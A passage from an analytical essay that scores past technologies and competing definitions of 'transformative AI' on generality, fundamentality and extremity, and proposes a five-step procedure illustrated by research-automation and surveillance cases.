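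Jervis knew about the arms race and thought much of it was irrational. His theory can therefore hold as advice, but it is weaker as a description of how the world changed. Still, the great powers have not fought a major war with one another since 1945, as he would expect. John Mueller, another political scientist, argued that memories of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent a third, even without nuclear weapons. Nobody can settle this because there is only one history to look at. Nuclear weapons probably made leaders more cautious about all-out war, but it is much less certain that they transformed great-power politics in general.

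The dispute also affects whether the change counts as irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that warfare will never be the same now that people know how to make nuclear weapons. But if Lieber and Press are right, new technology could end the stalemate between nuclear powers even though that knowledge would remain.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called nuclear power a general-purpose technology in a 2019 footnote, but their later version says that neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power "are broadly considered" to be one. The later view is more convincing, because nuclear power stations have one main product, electricity, which customers cannot tell from electricity made with coal. However, the later version contrasts electricity with nuclear weapons and then supports the contrast with the effects of nuclear power. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons need separate scores, because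 they use the same physics but have quite different effects on society.

### Computers and the internet

Computers have improved far faster than electricity did, but at first they spread less evenly. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the two in the United States. They dated the start of the electricity era to 1894, when electricity's share of horsepower in the typical industry reached about 1 per cent, and the start of the information technology era to 1971, when information technology's share of capital reached the same level.

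Manufacturers in every branch adopted electricity at about the same time. Some industries adopted computers quickly, by 1975, while others bought few until after 1985. Households adopted home computers about as fast as they had adopted electricity. The price of electricity fell by a factor of 10 relative to other consumer prices, while the price of computing fell by a factor of 10,000. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore considered electricity more pervasive and information technology more "revolutionary".

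"Revolutionary" here describes how fast the machines improved, while extremity is about how much society changed. The comparison is also out of date, since it ends around 2003. Hardly anyone used the internet in 1990, but more than five billion people do now, most of them on phones, so computers have probably caught up on generality.

Information and communications technology raised productivity early by historical standards. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, by Crafts, compares American figures for the technology with his estimates for steam. It added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker from 1974 to 1990, and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. Even the first figure is well above steam's best, 0.38. The American statistics make a larger allowance for improvements in quality, which adds a little under 0.2 points to the figure for computers, but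 that figure would still be higher than steam's without it. Crafts suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers sooner. However, American productivity growth slowed again from about 2005, so the boost was large but fairly short.

Fundamentality is the hardest dimension to score for computers. David and Wright argued in 2003 that the personal computer had changed the look of office work more than its organisation. In the 1980s it replaced single-task machines, such as word processors, because it was more flexible. People used it to make smarter-looking documents and more reports, and many large companies used it mainly as a screen for their old mainframe. David and Wright compared this with group drive because in both cases firms had added the new technology without redesigning the work around it.

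They expected networks and hand-held devices to change that, and they were largely right. Warehouses, taxi firms, banks and newspapers have reorganised around the internet. In 2020, tens of millions of office workers moved their jobs home within weeks, which would have been impossible in 1990. People also use the internet to find partners, follow the news and talk to their families. Still, most people who worked in an office, a hospital or a school in 1990 would recognise the same job today, whereas a hunter-gatherer would have recognised little of a farmer's year.

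### The scores

In the table, the second column gives Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own judgements, and the other columns give new scores based on the evidence above.

| Technology | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Generality | Fundamentality | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant domestication | Very high on all three, for the agricultural revolution as a whole (2019) | Very high | Very high | Very high in total, very low per year |
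| Steam power | Very high on all three, for the industrial revolution as a whole (2019) | Low in 1830, high by 1900 | High, more so in America than in Britain | Moderate |
| Electricity | Very broad, but less extreme than the industrial revolution (later version) | Very high | High | High in America in the 1920s, uncertain elsewhere |
| Nuclear weapons | Narrow but extreme (later version) | Low | Low for daily life, disputed for great-power politics | Very high for destructive power, disputed for politics |
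| Computers and the internet | A general-purpose technology, with no score for each dimension | Very high | Moderate to high | High |

No technology scores very high on all three dimensions if extremity requires speed. Ristuccia and Solomou reach a similar conclusion using three criteria of their own, which are the width of a technology's spread, the depth of its benefits and the speed of its adoption. They complain that economists pay too much attention to width, and argue that if a general-purpose technology must have all three, history contains no examples.

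### Clusters of technologies

The scores for steam are much lower than the rating for the industrial revolution because steam was only one part of it. Economists who study "long waves" of growth expect this, since they attribute each wave to a cluster of inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone match each of Robert Ayres's five technological transformations to one or more general-purpose technologies:

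| Period | Transformation | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to large-scale use of coal | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones and motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
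| From about 1980 | Computers combine with telecommunications | Computer, internet |

Ayres treats the first two transformations as the first industrial revolution. But steam contributed most to British growth between 1850 and 1870, after both had ended, and the surge in American factories came in the 1920s, between the third and fourth transformations. His dates fit the arrival of the technologies better than their effects, so looking for extreme change only within his periods would miss two of the best-documented cases.

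Clusters also make it hard to divide the credit. Suppose electric motors alone raise a factory's output by 5 per cent, a new layout alone does nothing, and the two together raise it by 30 per cent. Without the motors, the factory would lose all 30 points, and without the layout it would lose 25. Crediting each with what the factory would lose without it gives 55 points, nearly twice the real gain. David and Wright faced this problem with the assembly line, automated handling of materials and new chemical processes, all of which spread alongside electric power. They treated these as subsidiary parts of electrification, partly for brevity. That choice is reasonable, but it makes electricity look more important.

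The same goes for institutions and habits. People in the Levant lived in settled villages before they domesticated any plants, so farming does not fully explain even settled life. It is often safer to score the whole cluster and then say what would probably have happened without one member. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be unusual here, because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

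### Cases with known endings

The five cases are also a biased sample, because everyone already knows they mattered. The economist Alexander Field compared eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies and found only three entries on all of them: steam, electricity and information technology. Those three have the best evidence, but they also shaped the concept. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add another bias. They acknowledge in a footnote that breadth and extremity may diverge, but say they focus on examples where the two vary together. Nuclear weapons, their main narrow example, are an exception.

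A fairer test would include technologies that disappointed people. Scorers would see only the evidence available at some fixed point, perhaps twenty years after the first practical use, and would not know what happened later. Steam and electricity might well fail, because so little of either was in use by then. Nuclear power might score higher than its later impact justified. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". There were only a few hundred computers in the world that year, and anyone scoring the prospects of the two technologies would very probably have ranked nuclear power above computing.

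## Where should the line for "transformative" be drawn?

A score does not settle whether a technology is transformative, because somebody still has to decide how high is high enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone dealt with this by turning the dimensions into levels. Their 2019 paper has two. AI is transformative if it changes society about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did, and radically transformative if the change is comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The 2020 and 2022 versions add a narrow level below these:

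| Level | The change AI could bring | Historical analogue | AI that might bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance that helps authoritarian governments suppress dissent |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important parts of life | Electricity, internal combustion engine | Large language models, offline reinforcement learning |
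| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Human-level AI, or a cluster of lesser AI technologies |

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions from records of earlier ones instead of by trial and error.

Moving from the first level to the second depends on breadth, but moving from the second to the third depends on extremity, so the scale does not measure the same property throughout.

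All three levels are defined by the change an AI system could bring, which makes a system hard to place in advance. This definition also makes nuclear weapons an awkward analogue for the narrow level, because a full-scale nuclear war would affect every part of life. They fit that level only if we judge them by their effects so far.

### What a single scale leaves out

Suppose breadth and extremity are each scored from 1 to 5. Technology A scores 5 for breadth and 2 for extremity, and technology B scores 2 for breadth and 5 for extremity. Both average 3.5. If breadth counts double, A averages 4 and B averages 3, and if extremity counts double, the order reverses. Anyone who ranks them therefore has to decide which dimension matters more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made that choice when they put nuclear weapons below electricity, since nuclear weapons are more extreme and electricity is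 broader.

Some combinations fit the levels badly:

| Combination | Example | Level in 2019 | Level since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and very extreme | Industrial revolution | Radically transformative | Radically transformative |
| Broad and fairly extreme | Electricity | Transformative | Transformative |
| Broad but mild | Light bulb | None | Unclear |
| Narrow but extreme | Nuclear weapons | No level of its own | Narrowly transformative |
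| Narrow and mild | Electric carving knife | None | None |

The light bulb, with its one-off boost to productivity, is only a possible example of a broad but mild change. An AI example might be an assistant that saves everyone ten minutes a day, about 1 per cent of their waking time, spread across work, shopping, health care and hobbies. If nobody could be persuaded to give the assistant up, it would arguably meet the wording of the middle level, which sets no minimum for the size of the change, even though few people would compare it with electricity.

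Under the 2019 scheme, a narrow but extreme change either counted as transformative, in the same category as electricity, or did not count at all. A separate level for narrow changes solves that problem, but without fundamentality as a criterion, it groups the collapse of the film market with nuclear weapons.

In a footnote, they admit that breadth and extremity can diverge, but defend the single scale by saying they let the two vary together for pragmatic reasons. This defence has some merit. They wanted to give policymakers a shared vocabulary, and nobody would remember a separate name for each of 25 combinations of scores. Large changes in one domain also tend to spread to others.

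However, the scale works worst in the cases where a government most needs to tell changes apart. A narrow but extreme change might call for a treaty between a few countries, while a broad but mild one might call for small adjustments in every department. People could keep the three names for conversation and give the score for each dimension separately when a decision depends on it.

### Do the lower levels come first?

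A society could reach radical transformation without passing through the lower levels, although the names of the levels suggest a sequence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe four ways radical transformation could happen. In a radical shift, no lesser transformation comes before it, while in an incremental shift AI passes through the lower levels first. Rapid and accelerated shifts fall between these two and give people some warning, but less than an incremental shift would.

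The order matters because preparation takes time. Suppose a government needs five years to set up a new system of unemployment benefits. If AI transforms one industry and then takes 15 years to reach the others, the government can wait for the first industry to change and still be ready ten years early. If the interval is only two years, a government that waits will be three years late. In a radical shift, no industry changes early enough to serve as a warning, so the government has to start preparing based on forecasts alone.

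An early transformation in one field could also fail to alert people in other fields who need to prepare. If AI transforms warfare first, for example, defence ministries will notice, but the officials who run pensions may learn little from it.

History is a poor guide to which shift to expect. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain but, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, did not lead directly to broader change. They suggest studying why steam power changed so much more than electricity did, but steam was only one part of the industrial revolution, so the comparison is biased against electricity.

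Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that AI could reach the middle level much faster than electricity did, because people can add it to information technology they already have. After earlier waves of automation, entrepreneurs found new work for people who had lost their jobs, but this time they might not have long enough to do so. A change at the middle level could therefore do more harm than a slower one at the top, although the definition of the middle level doesn't consider speed.

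### General-purpose or revolutionary

The 2019 scheme is close to Garfinkel's distinction between general-purpose and revolutionary technologies. He argues that general-purpose technologies typically bring broad economic, military and political changes, but gradually and at different times in different places, because many things slow them down. AI would probably bring a much more profound change if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains. He considers the agricultural and industrial revolutions the closest precedents for such a change.

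Garfinkel uses "general-purpose" to describe how general a technology is, and "revolutionary" to describe how fundamental and extreme the resulting change is. Neither term covers a narrow technology, so his scheme leaves out nuclear weapons. His lower category, "general-purpose", also may not match the "transformative" level. The two differ on the laser, for example, if it counts as a general-purpose technology.

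### Radical changes in power

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, defined transformative AI in 2018 as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". A radical change in any one of these is enough, so the definition covers narrow changes as well as broad ones. It is based on extremity and partly on fundamentality, since welfare, wealth and power matter to almost everyone. It does not require changes to be irreversible, and it does not mention speed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that it leaves open what counts as radical.

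An AI surveillance system that made it impossible to organise opposition to one country's government would be transformative on Dafoe's definition, because it would radically change who holds power. If people there kept the same jobs and the economy grew at the same rate as before, the system would not be transformative on any definition based only on work or economic growth.

In the same year, the political scientist Michael Horowitz defined the term differently, as AI that can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition depends on the system's abilities and not on any of the three dimensions, so a versatile chatbot that nobody used would still qualify.

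### Half of all work

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50 per cent of economically useful work. They acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had not agreed on a threshold.

Their own 2018 survey shows how much the threshold matters. They asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing half of these tasks by 2028, 90 per cent of them by 2043 and 99 per cent of them by 2068. These forecasts are now old, but the same respondents gave all three answers, so the 40-year gap between the first and last dates comes entirely from drawing the line at 99 per cent of tasks instead of half.

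The survey counted distinct tasks rather than hours of work. If one of a clerk's ten tasks, typing in data, takes up 60 per cent of the working day, an AI system that does only the typing takes over 10 per cent of the clerk's tasks but 60 per cent of the hours. The survey also asked what AI could feasibly do, while the definition requires AI to replace people. A hospital might keep all its radiologists for legal reasons even if software could read every scan.

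A further difficulty is that the tasks people do change over time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, raise this problem with a similar proposal by the investor Vinod Khosla, who set the line at 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. They point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. People moved on to other work, much of which did not exist then.

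Anyone using such a line therefore has to choose between a fixed list of tasks and an updated one. If the list is fixed in 1800, society has crossed the line, but it took up to two centuries. If researchers update the list every year, machines could keep taking over old tasks indefinitely without ever reaching half, as long as people kept finding new ones. A fixed list with a deadline is better because it takes some account of speed.

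The 50 per cent line measures generality, but only within paid work. It partly reflects fundamentality, since earning a living is a basic part of life. It does not measure extremity unless someone adds a deadline, and it excludes war, politics and family life.

### Growth ten times faster

Forecasters at Open Philanthropy preferred a line based on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts her threshold at roughly 20 to 30 per cent growth a year and calls anything above 30 per cent "explosive growth".

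| Growth per year | Time to double | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent (roughly the current rate) | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times as large |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times as large |

The two ends of Cotra's range are far apart. After ten years, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be more than twice the size of one growing at 20 per cent.

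The factor of ten has some basis in history. Davidson estimates that the growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, then a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 per cent. But the comparison with the industrial revolution works only as a ratio, because growth during that period never came anywhere near 20 per cent a year. A fixed threshold at that level would exclude the industrial revolution itself.

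Economists have also proposed a much lower line. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal now define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 per cent a year, the line would be at 3 to 5 per cent. Productivity growth in American manufacturing passed 5 per cent in the 1920s, when factories were adopting electric motors. A technology like electricity could therefore reach this line if its gains spread to the whole economy, but it could not reach Cotra's. An AI boom that raised productivity growth from 1 to 4 per cent for 20 years could meet the economists' definition and still fall far short of Cotra's.

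Thresholds based on economic growth measure extremity only in economic output. They also account for speed, which most of the other definitions leave out, but they do not measure generality or fundamentality. In principle, output could grow by 30 per cent a year because robots were building ever more robots and data centres in a desert, while most people lived much as before.

The opposite can also happen, because some benefits never appear in the figures. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what GDP misses, including free digital goods and better personalised services. If a free AI doctor replaced most paid appointments, people could be much healthier while measured output fell.

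### When half the work goes but growth stays low

The work line and the growth line can give different results even if AI does everything its developers hope for. Suppose making any product requires two tasks that take equal hours, and AI takes over one completely, at no cost. AI has then replaced people in half of the original work, and output doubles if all the workers move to the other task.

Whether it also passes Cotra's line depends on how long the doubling takes. Over 20 years, it adds only about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth. Over three years, it adds about 26 points, but growth then returns to its old rate because the doubling happens only once. To sustain explosive growth, AI would have to keep taking over the tasks that hold production back, or keep improving the technology used for them.

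Economists call such tasks bottlenecks and disagree about how much they matter. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which extensive automation leads to explosive growth and others in which bottlenecks keep growth modest. Davidson takes the bottleneck objection seriously but still finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible, though far from certain. In the most thorough survey of economists he could find, every respondent thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average up to 2100. He notes that the survey did not ask about advanced AI. Economists who expect bottlenecks could accept that AI will take over most present-day work and still deny that it will be transformative in Cotra's sense.

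### Full automation

Some economists draw the line at the ability to automate all human work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as a set of algorithms that would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The algorithms would automate all human work "if implemented", so the definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

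Their model shows why they draw the line there. In one version of it, people and AI together supply the thinking that production needs:

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

S is the total supply of thinking, H is the amount people contribute, A is the amount AI contributes, and β is the weight on the human part. The important number is ω, which describes how easily AI can substitute for people. The work requires both people and AI if ω is below zero, but AI can do it alone if ω is between zero and one.

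Suppose β is one half and people contribute 1 unit. If ω is −1, raising AI's contribution from 1 to 100 increases S from 1 to only 1.98, and no amount of AI could raise it above 2. If ω is 1, the same increase raises S to 50.5. If people then stopped working altogether, S would still be 50.

Growiec and colleagues distinguish three stages: AI as a tool, AI that can fully automate some essential tasks, and AI that can fully automate all of them. They count only the last as transformative. This line is much stricter than 50 per cent. A system that did 99 per cent of all work could easily satisfy the work line and Dafoe's definition, but it would fall short of this one if people still had to do the remaining 1 per cent.

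Growiec and colleagues also quote Karnofsky's definition, but it differs from theirs. Neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution came close to automating all work. And if every government banned AI from most jobs, machines that could do everything would meet their definition without causing the transition that Karnofsky's requires. Full automation could also raise output only slowly, because in their model production still needs chips, robots and other equipment, whose supply limits growth once AI can do all the thinking.

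Other economists use a similar line but restrict it to mental work. At a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked speakers to assume that AI would become a "country of geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses this phrase for millions of AI systems that match the best human minds in virtually every field and think 10 to 100 times faster. The economist Ben Jones argued there that experiments, regulators and people's willingness to adopt new things would still limit the pace of innovation. So a country of geniuses might exist for years before it raised productivity growth enough to meet Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's own definition.

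Definitions based on full automation measure the generality of what AI can do, but not fundamentality or extremity, because they do not require anything to have changed.

### Choosing a line

The table summarises what each definition requires of a change. "Partly" means that it covers the dimension only indirectly or in one area.

| Definition | Generality | Fundamentality | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
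| "Transformative" level, since 2020 | Yes | No | No minimum |
| "Radically transformative" level, since 2020 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garfinkel's "revolutionary technology" | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Dafoe | No | Partly | Yes |
| 50 per cent of work | Partly | Partly | No |
| Growth of 20 to 30 per cent | No | No | Partly, for output |
| Full automation | Partly, for ability | No | No |

The best line depends on the decision it will inform. A finance ministry that relies on wage taxes should watch how much paid work AI has replaced, because its revenue could shrink even while the economy boomed. Pascual Restrepo, another speaker at the 2025 conference, has a model in which workers' share of income eventually approaches zero. An agency trying to prevent coups or wars would do better with Dafoe's definition, since AI could change the balance of power long before it replaced half of all workers.

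For general discussion, the three levels are the most useful scheme here because only they put nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution in separate categories. They would work better if the middle level required a minimum degree of extremity, so that an assistant that saves everyone ten minutes a day would not qualify. The narrow level also needs a test of how much the domain matters, which would restore part of the fundamentality dimension.

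## Can a future AI system be judged before its effects arrive?

Generality, fundamentality and extremity all describe changes in society, so an AI system that nobody has used yet cannot be scored on them. This is a problem for a finance ministry that wants to know whether a system is transformative before it changes tax revenue.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI of 101 definitions covering 69 terms for advanced AI, warns that people may be able to call a system "transformative" only in retrospect, once it has had time to spread through the economy. Terms that define AI by its impact would then be reactive and less suitable for regulation, though the institute considers them particularly appropriate for research on how AI affects society.

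Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each of their levels by the change an AI technology has the "potential" to bring, so that people can use the terms before they know the outcome. They admit they can only hypothesise about which systems belong at which level.

### What does "potential" mean?

This reply works only if some technologies lack transformative potential. In the loosest sense, a technology has the potential for any change it might conceivably contribute to. A pocket calculator could help a physicist make a discovery that ends the use of fossil fuels, so even the calculator would be potentially transformative.

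In a stricter sense, an AI system has the potential for a change if it would probably cause that change under stated conditions. A glass is fragile in the same way, even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if somebody did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come close to this sense when they write that AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing if it came into wide use. Growiec and colleagues also attach a condition when they define transformative AI by what it would automate "if implemented".

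The condition under which a system is judged has to be realistic. Almost any AI system would look transformative if every firm and household reorganised around it, just as almost any glass would break under a heavy enough weight. A useful condition specifies who uses the system, for what and by when, such as "half of all hospitals use it for diagnosis within ten years". It also shouldn't ignore the technology's own faults. Nuclear power would have had much larger effects if every country had built hundreds of reactors, but they didn't, partly because reactors cost too much.

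*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that people often confuse. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products, and only later does it measurably affect society. A claim about potential has to cover all three stages, which means combining at least two probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that hospitals widely adopt an AI doctor, and a 70 per cent chance that wide adoption would change health care irreversibly. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. Two people who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether the AI doctor is transformative, if one relies on the 70 per cent and the other on the 21 per cent.

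A glass's fragility is easier to judge than an AI system's potential to be transformative, because anyone can break a few similar glasses, but nobody can rerun history with the first AI system of its kind. Calling such a system "potentially transformative" is therefore a forecast, and like other forecasts it should come with a probability and a date.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a project that collects such forecasts every month from 339 experts. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the results of a question about AI's impact by 2040. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts gave a 32 per cent chance that its impact would at least match that of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the industrial revolution. They gave a 15 per cent chance that it would matter no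 more than a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that repeated the question, so readers can see how opinion is changing.

Probabilities like these are more informative than a yes or no. But the question combines all three dimensions into one scale, so an expert who expects a narrow but extreme change could give the same answer as one who expects a broad but mild one.

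### One model, a class of models, or all of AI?

A forecast also has to specify whether it is about a single AI system, a whole field or several technologies together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply their levels to "any AI technology or application", which could mean a single product or a whole field, and suggest that a cluster of AI technologies could be transformative together. Cotra's forecasts are narrower. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, they concern a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would have at least as profound an impact as the industrial revolution if people ran many copies of it. Epoch AI adds that the effects could come from more than one model, but considers the single-model assumption a reasonable approximation.

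The choice of unit can change the verdict. Suppose 200 million people use a model for work, study and medical advice, and two rival companies sell models that are nearly as good:

| Unit | What would happen if it disappeared | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The one model | Most users would switch to a rival within weeks | Not transformative |
| All models of that kind | Users would have to go back to older methods | Possibly transformative |
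| AI as a whole | Banks would also lose fraud detection, and phones would lose translation and speech recognition | More likely transformative |

Widening the unit of analysis can only add to the areas of life affected. Someone who wants to conclude that a technology is transformative can therefore keep widening the unit until they can, much as researchers can make AI patents look more general by choosing different keywords.

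A very narrow unit has the opposite problem. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, and each lets its users produce 10 per cent more than the one before. None is transformative compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply output by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

Whether to judge a single model or AI as a whole depends on the decision. A regulator who has to approve or block one model should ask what it adds to the models people can already use. A ministry planning its pension system should consider AI as a whole, because pension revenue does not depend on which company's model replaces workers.

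### A procedure in five steps

There is no standard method for judging a system's potential on the three dimensions. The following procedure is new and untested.

1. **Fix the unit, the period and the baseline.** The baseline is what would probably happen over the same period without the system.
2. **List the areas of life it could affect.** The list should be the same for every technology. One possible list is work, education, health, food, housing and transport, family life, leisure, government, policing and war.
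3. **Estimate each dimension as a range.** This requires at least two conditions of adoption, one cautious and one ambitious, with a score for each dimension under both.
4. **Check irreversibility.** Assessors ask who might want to undo the change, and whether they would have the knowledge and resources to do it.
5. **Apply a threshold.** Assessors should choose it before they see the scores.

The scores could run from 1 to 5. The cut-off points below are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favourite technology.

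| Score | Generality: areas changed, out of ten | Fundamentality: people whose ordinary day it rearranges | Extremity: change in the main measure, compared with the baseline change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Under 1 per cent | Less than 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 to 5 per cent | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 20 per cent | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 4 | 6 or 7 | 20 to 50 per cent | 2 to 3 times |
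| 5 | 8 or more | Over 50 per cent | More than 3 times |

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how organisations come to depend on an AI system. They redesign their procedures around its outputs, their staff learn to work with it, and they build other systems on the assumption that it will keep running. Assessors checking for irreversibility can look for these signs early. A hospital could give up its scan-reading software much more easily if it still employed people who can read scans unaided.

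### A system that automates most research

Karnofsky uses the term "PASTA" for AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A weaker hypothetical system would take over four-fifths of researchers' work. To judge it, we take all such systems as the unit, 20 years as the period, and research at its present pace as the baseline.

The remaining fifth of the work limits how much faster research can go. Kwa, who studies how much AI speeds up researchers, applies the same reasoning to programming. If AI instantly does a share *a* of the work, the work as a whole can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as fast. If AI does four-fifths, the limit is five times the old speed.

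Experiments could lower the limit further. If a typical project takes ten years, and researchers spend five of them waiting for patients to respond or regulators to decide, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed. A reasonable range for the speedup is therefore two to five times.

Discoveries also take time to reach ordinary use, as electricity did. Software can spread much faster, and Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Suppose the delay is 15 years in the cautious case and 5 years in the ambitious one, with or without AI. The extra progress that has reached ordinary use by the end of the period, in years at the old rate, is:

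extra progress = (research speed − 1) × (length of period − delay)

| | Cautious case | Ambitious case |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed | 2 times | 5 times |
| Delay before use | 15 years | 5 years |
| Extra progress in use after 20 years | 5 years | 60 years |
| Total progress compared with the baseline | 1.25 times | 4 times |
| Generality | 2 | 5 |
| Fundamentality | 1 | 4 |
| Extremity | 2 | 5 |

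Only the extremity scores follow from the arithmetic. The other scores are guesses, based on the assumption that faster research mainly changes work and health in the cautious case, and nearly every area of life in the ambitious one.

If income per head normally grows by 2 per cent a year and all of that growth comes from research, it would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year in the cautious case and 8.2 per cent in the ambitious one. At 8.2 per cent, income per head would nearly quintuple in 20 years. That rate is much higher than the twentieth-century average but well below the 20 to 30 per cent in Cotra's definition.

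Even the ambitious case may be an underestimate. If AI did 95 per cent of the work instead of 80, the limit would rise from 5 times to 20. AI could also speed up research on AI itself, and so reach that share sooner. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a risk report by Anthropic partly for overlooking this possibility. METR thinks AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

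The discoveries would be practically irreversible, because nobody can make the whole world forget how to produce a vaccine. Dependence on the system could be reversed if universities kept training scientists, since people could go back to doing research themselves, though more slowly. After a generation without that training, few people would know how.

### A system that transforms only surveillance

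A country of 50 million people might have 10,000 security officers, each able to follow the messages of 50 people. Together they could watch 500,000 people, or 1 per cent of the population. If AI read all the messages and officers checked only what it flagged, they could watch everyone. The unit is the set of surveillance tools the government uses, the period is again 20 years, and the baseline is surveillance by human officers.

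In the cautious case, courts let the police use the system only on people who are already suspects. The share of people under surveillance hardly changes, so the system scores 1 on every dimension. Parliament could also cancel it, so it fails the irreversibility check and is not even narrowly transformative.

In the ambitious case, the government watches everyone. Extremity is 5, because the share of people under surveillance rises from 1 to 100 per cent. Generality is 2, because the system changes policing and government. Fundamentality might be 3, if one person in ten stops going to meetings or seeing certain friends. The fundamentality score leaves out people who never planned to protest but have lost the chance to.

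The government could easily switch off the system's cameras and computers, but anyone trying to force it to do so would first have to organise, and the system would find them. The change could therefore be practically irreversible for people inside the country, though a split in the government or pressure from abroad might still reverse it.

Whether surveillance proves transformative depends mainly on courts and governments, while for research it depends more on technical bottlenecks and delays. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2016 that whether a leap in surveillance counted as transformative in his sense would depend on how it played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that surveillance could have much wider effects than they suggest if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. The government might then use it to control schools, workplaces and religion too, and its generality would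 be far higher than 2.

### Should the scores be added or multiplied?

Assessors could add the three scores, multiply them, or set a minimum for each. In the table below, a technology passes if it does at least as well as one that scores 3 on every dimension. Depending on the method, that means a sum of at least 9, a product of at least 27, or no score below 3.

| Case | Generality, fundamentality, extremity | Sum | Product | Minimum of 3 on each |
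|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, ambitious | 5, 4, 5 | 14, passes | 100, passes | Passes |
| Research, cautious | 2, 1, 2 | 5, fails | 4, fails | Fails |
| Surveillance, ambitious | 2, 3, 5 | 10, passes | 30, passes | Fails |
| The same, with policing and government listed as one area | 1, 3, 5 | 9, passes | 15, fails | Fails |
| Farming, with extremity judged by speed | 5, 5, 1 | 11, passes | 25, fails | Fails |

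The research system gets the same verdict under all three rules, but the verdict on surveillance varies by rule. If assessors multiply the scores, the surveillance verdict depends on whether they list policing and government separately.

When assessors add the scores, a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. This suits a funder who cares about the total effect and not about where it falls. Multiplying the scores gives very low ones more weight, but the result depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same five steps were numbered from 2 to 6 instead of from 1 to 5, farming would score 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 and pass the threshold of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

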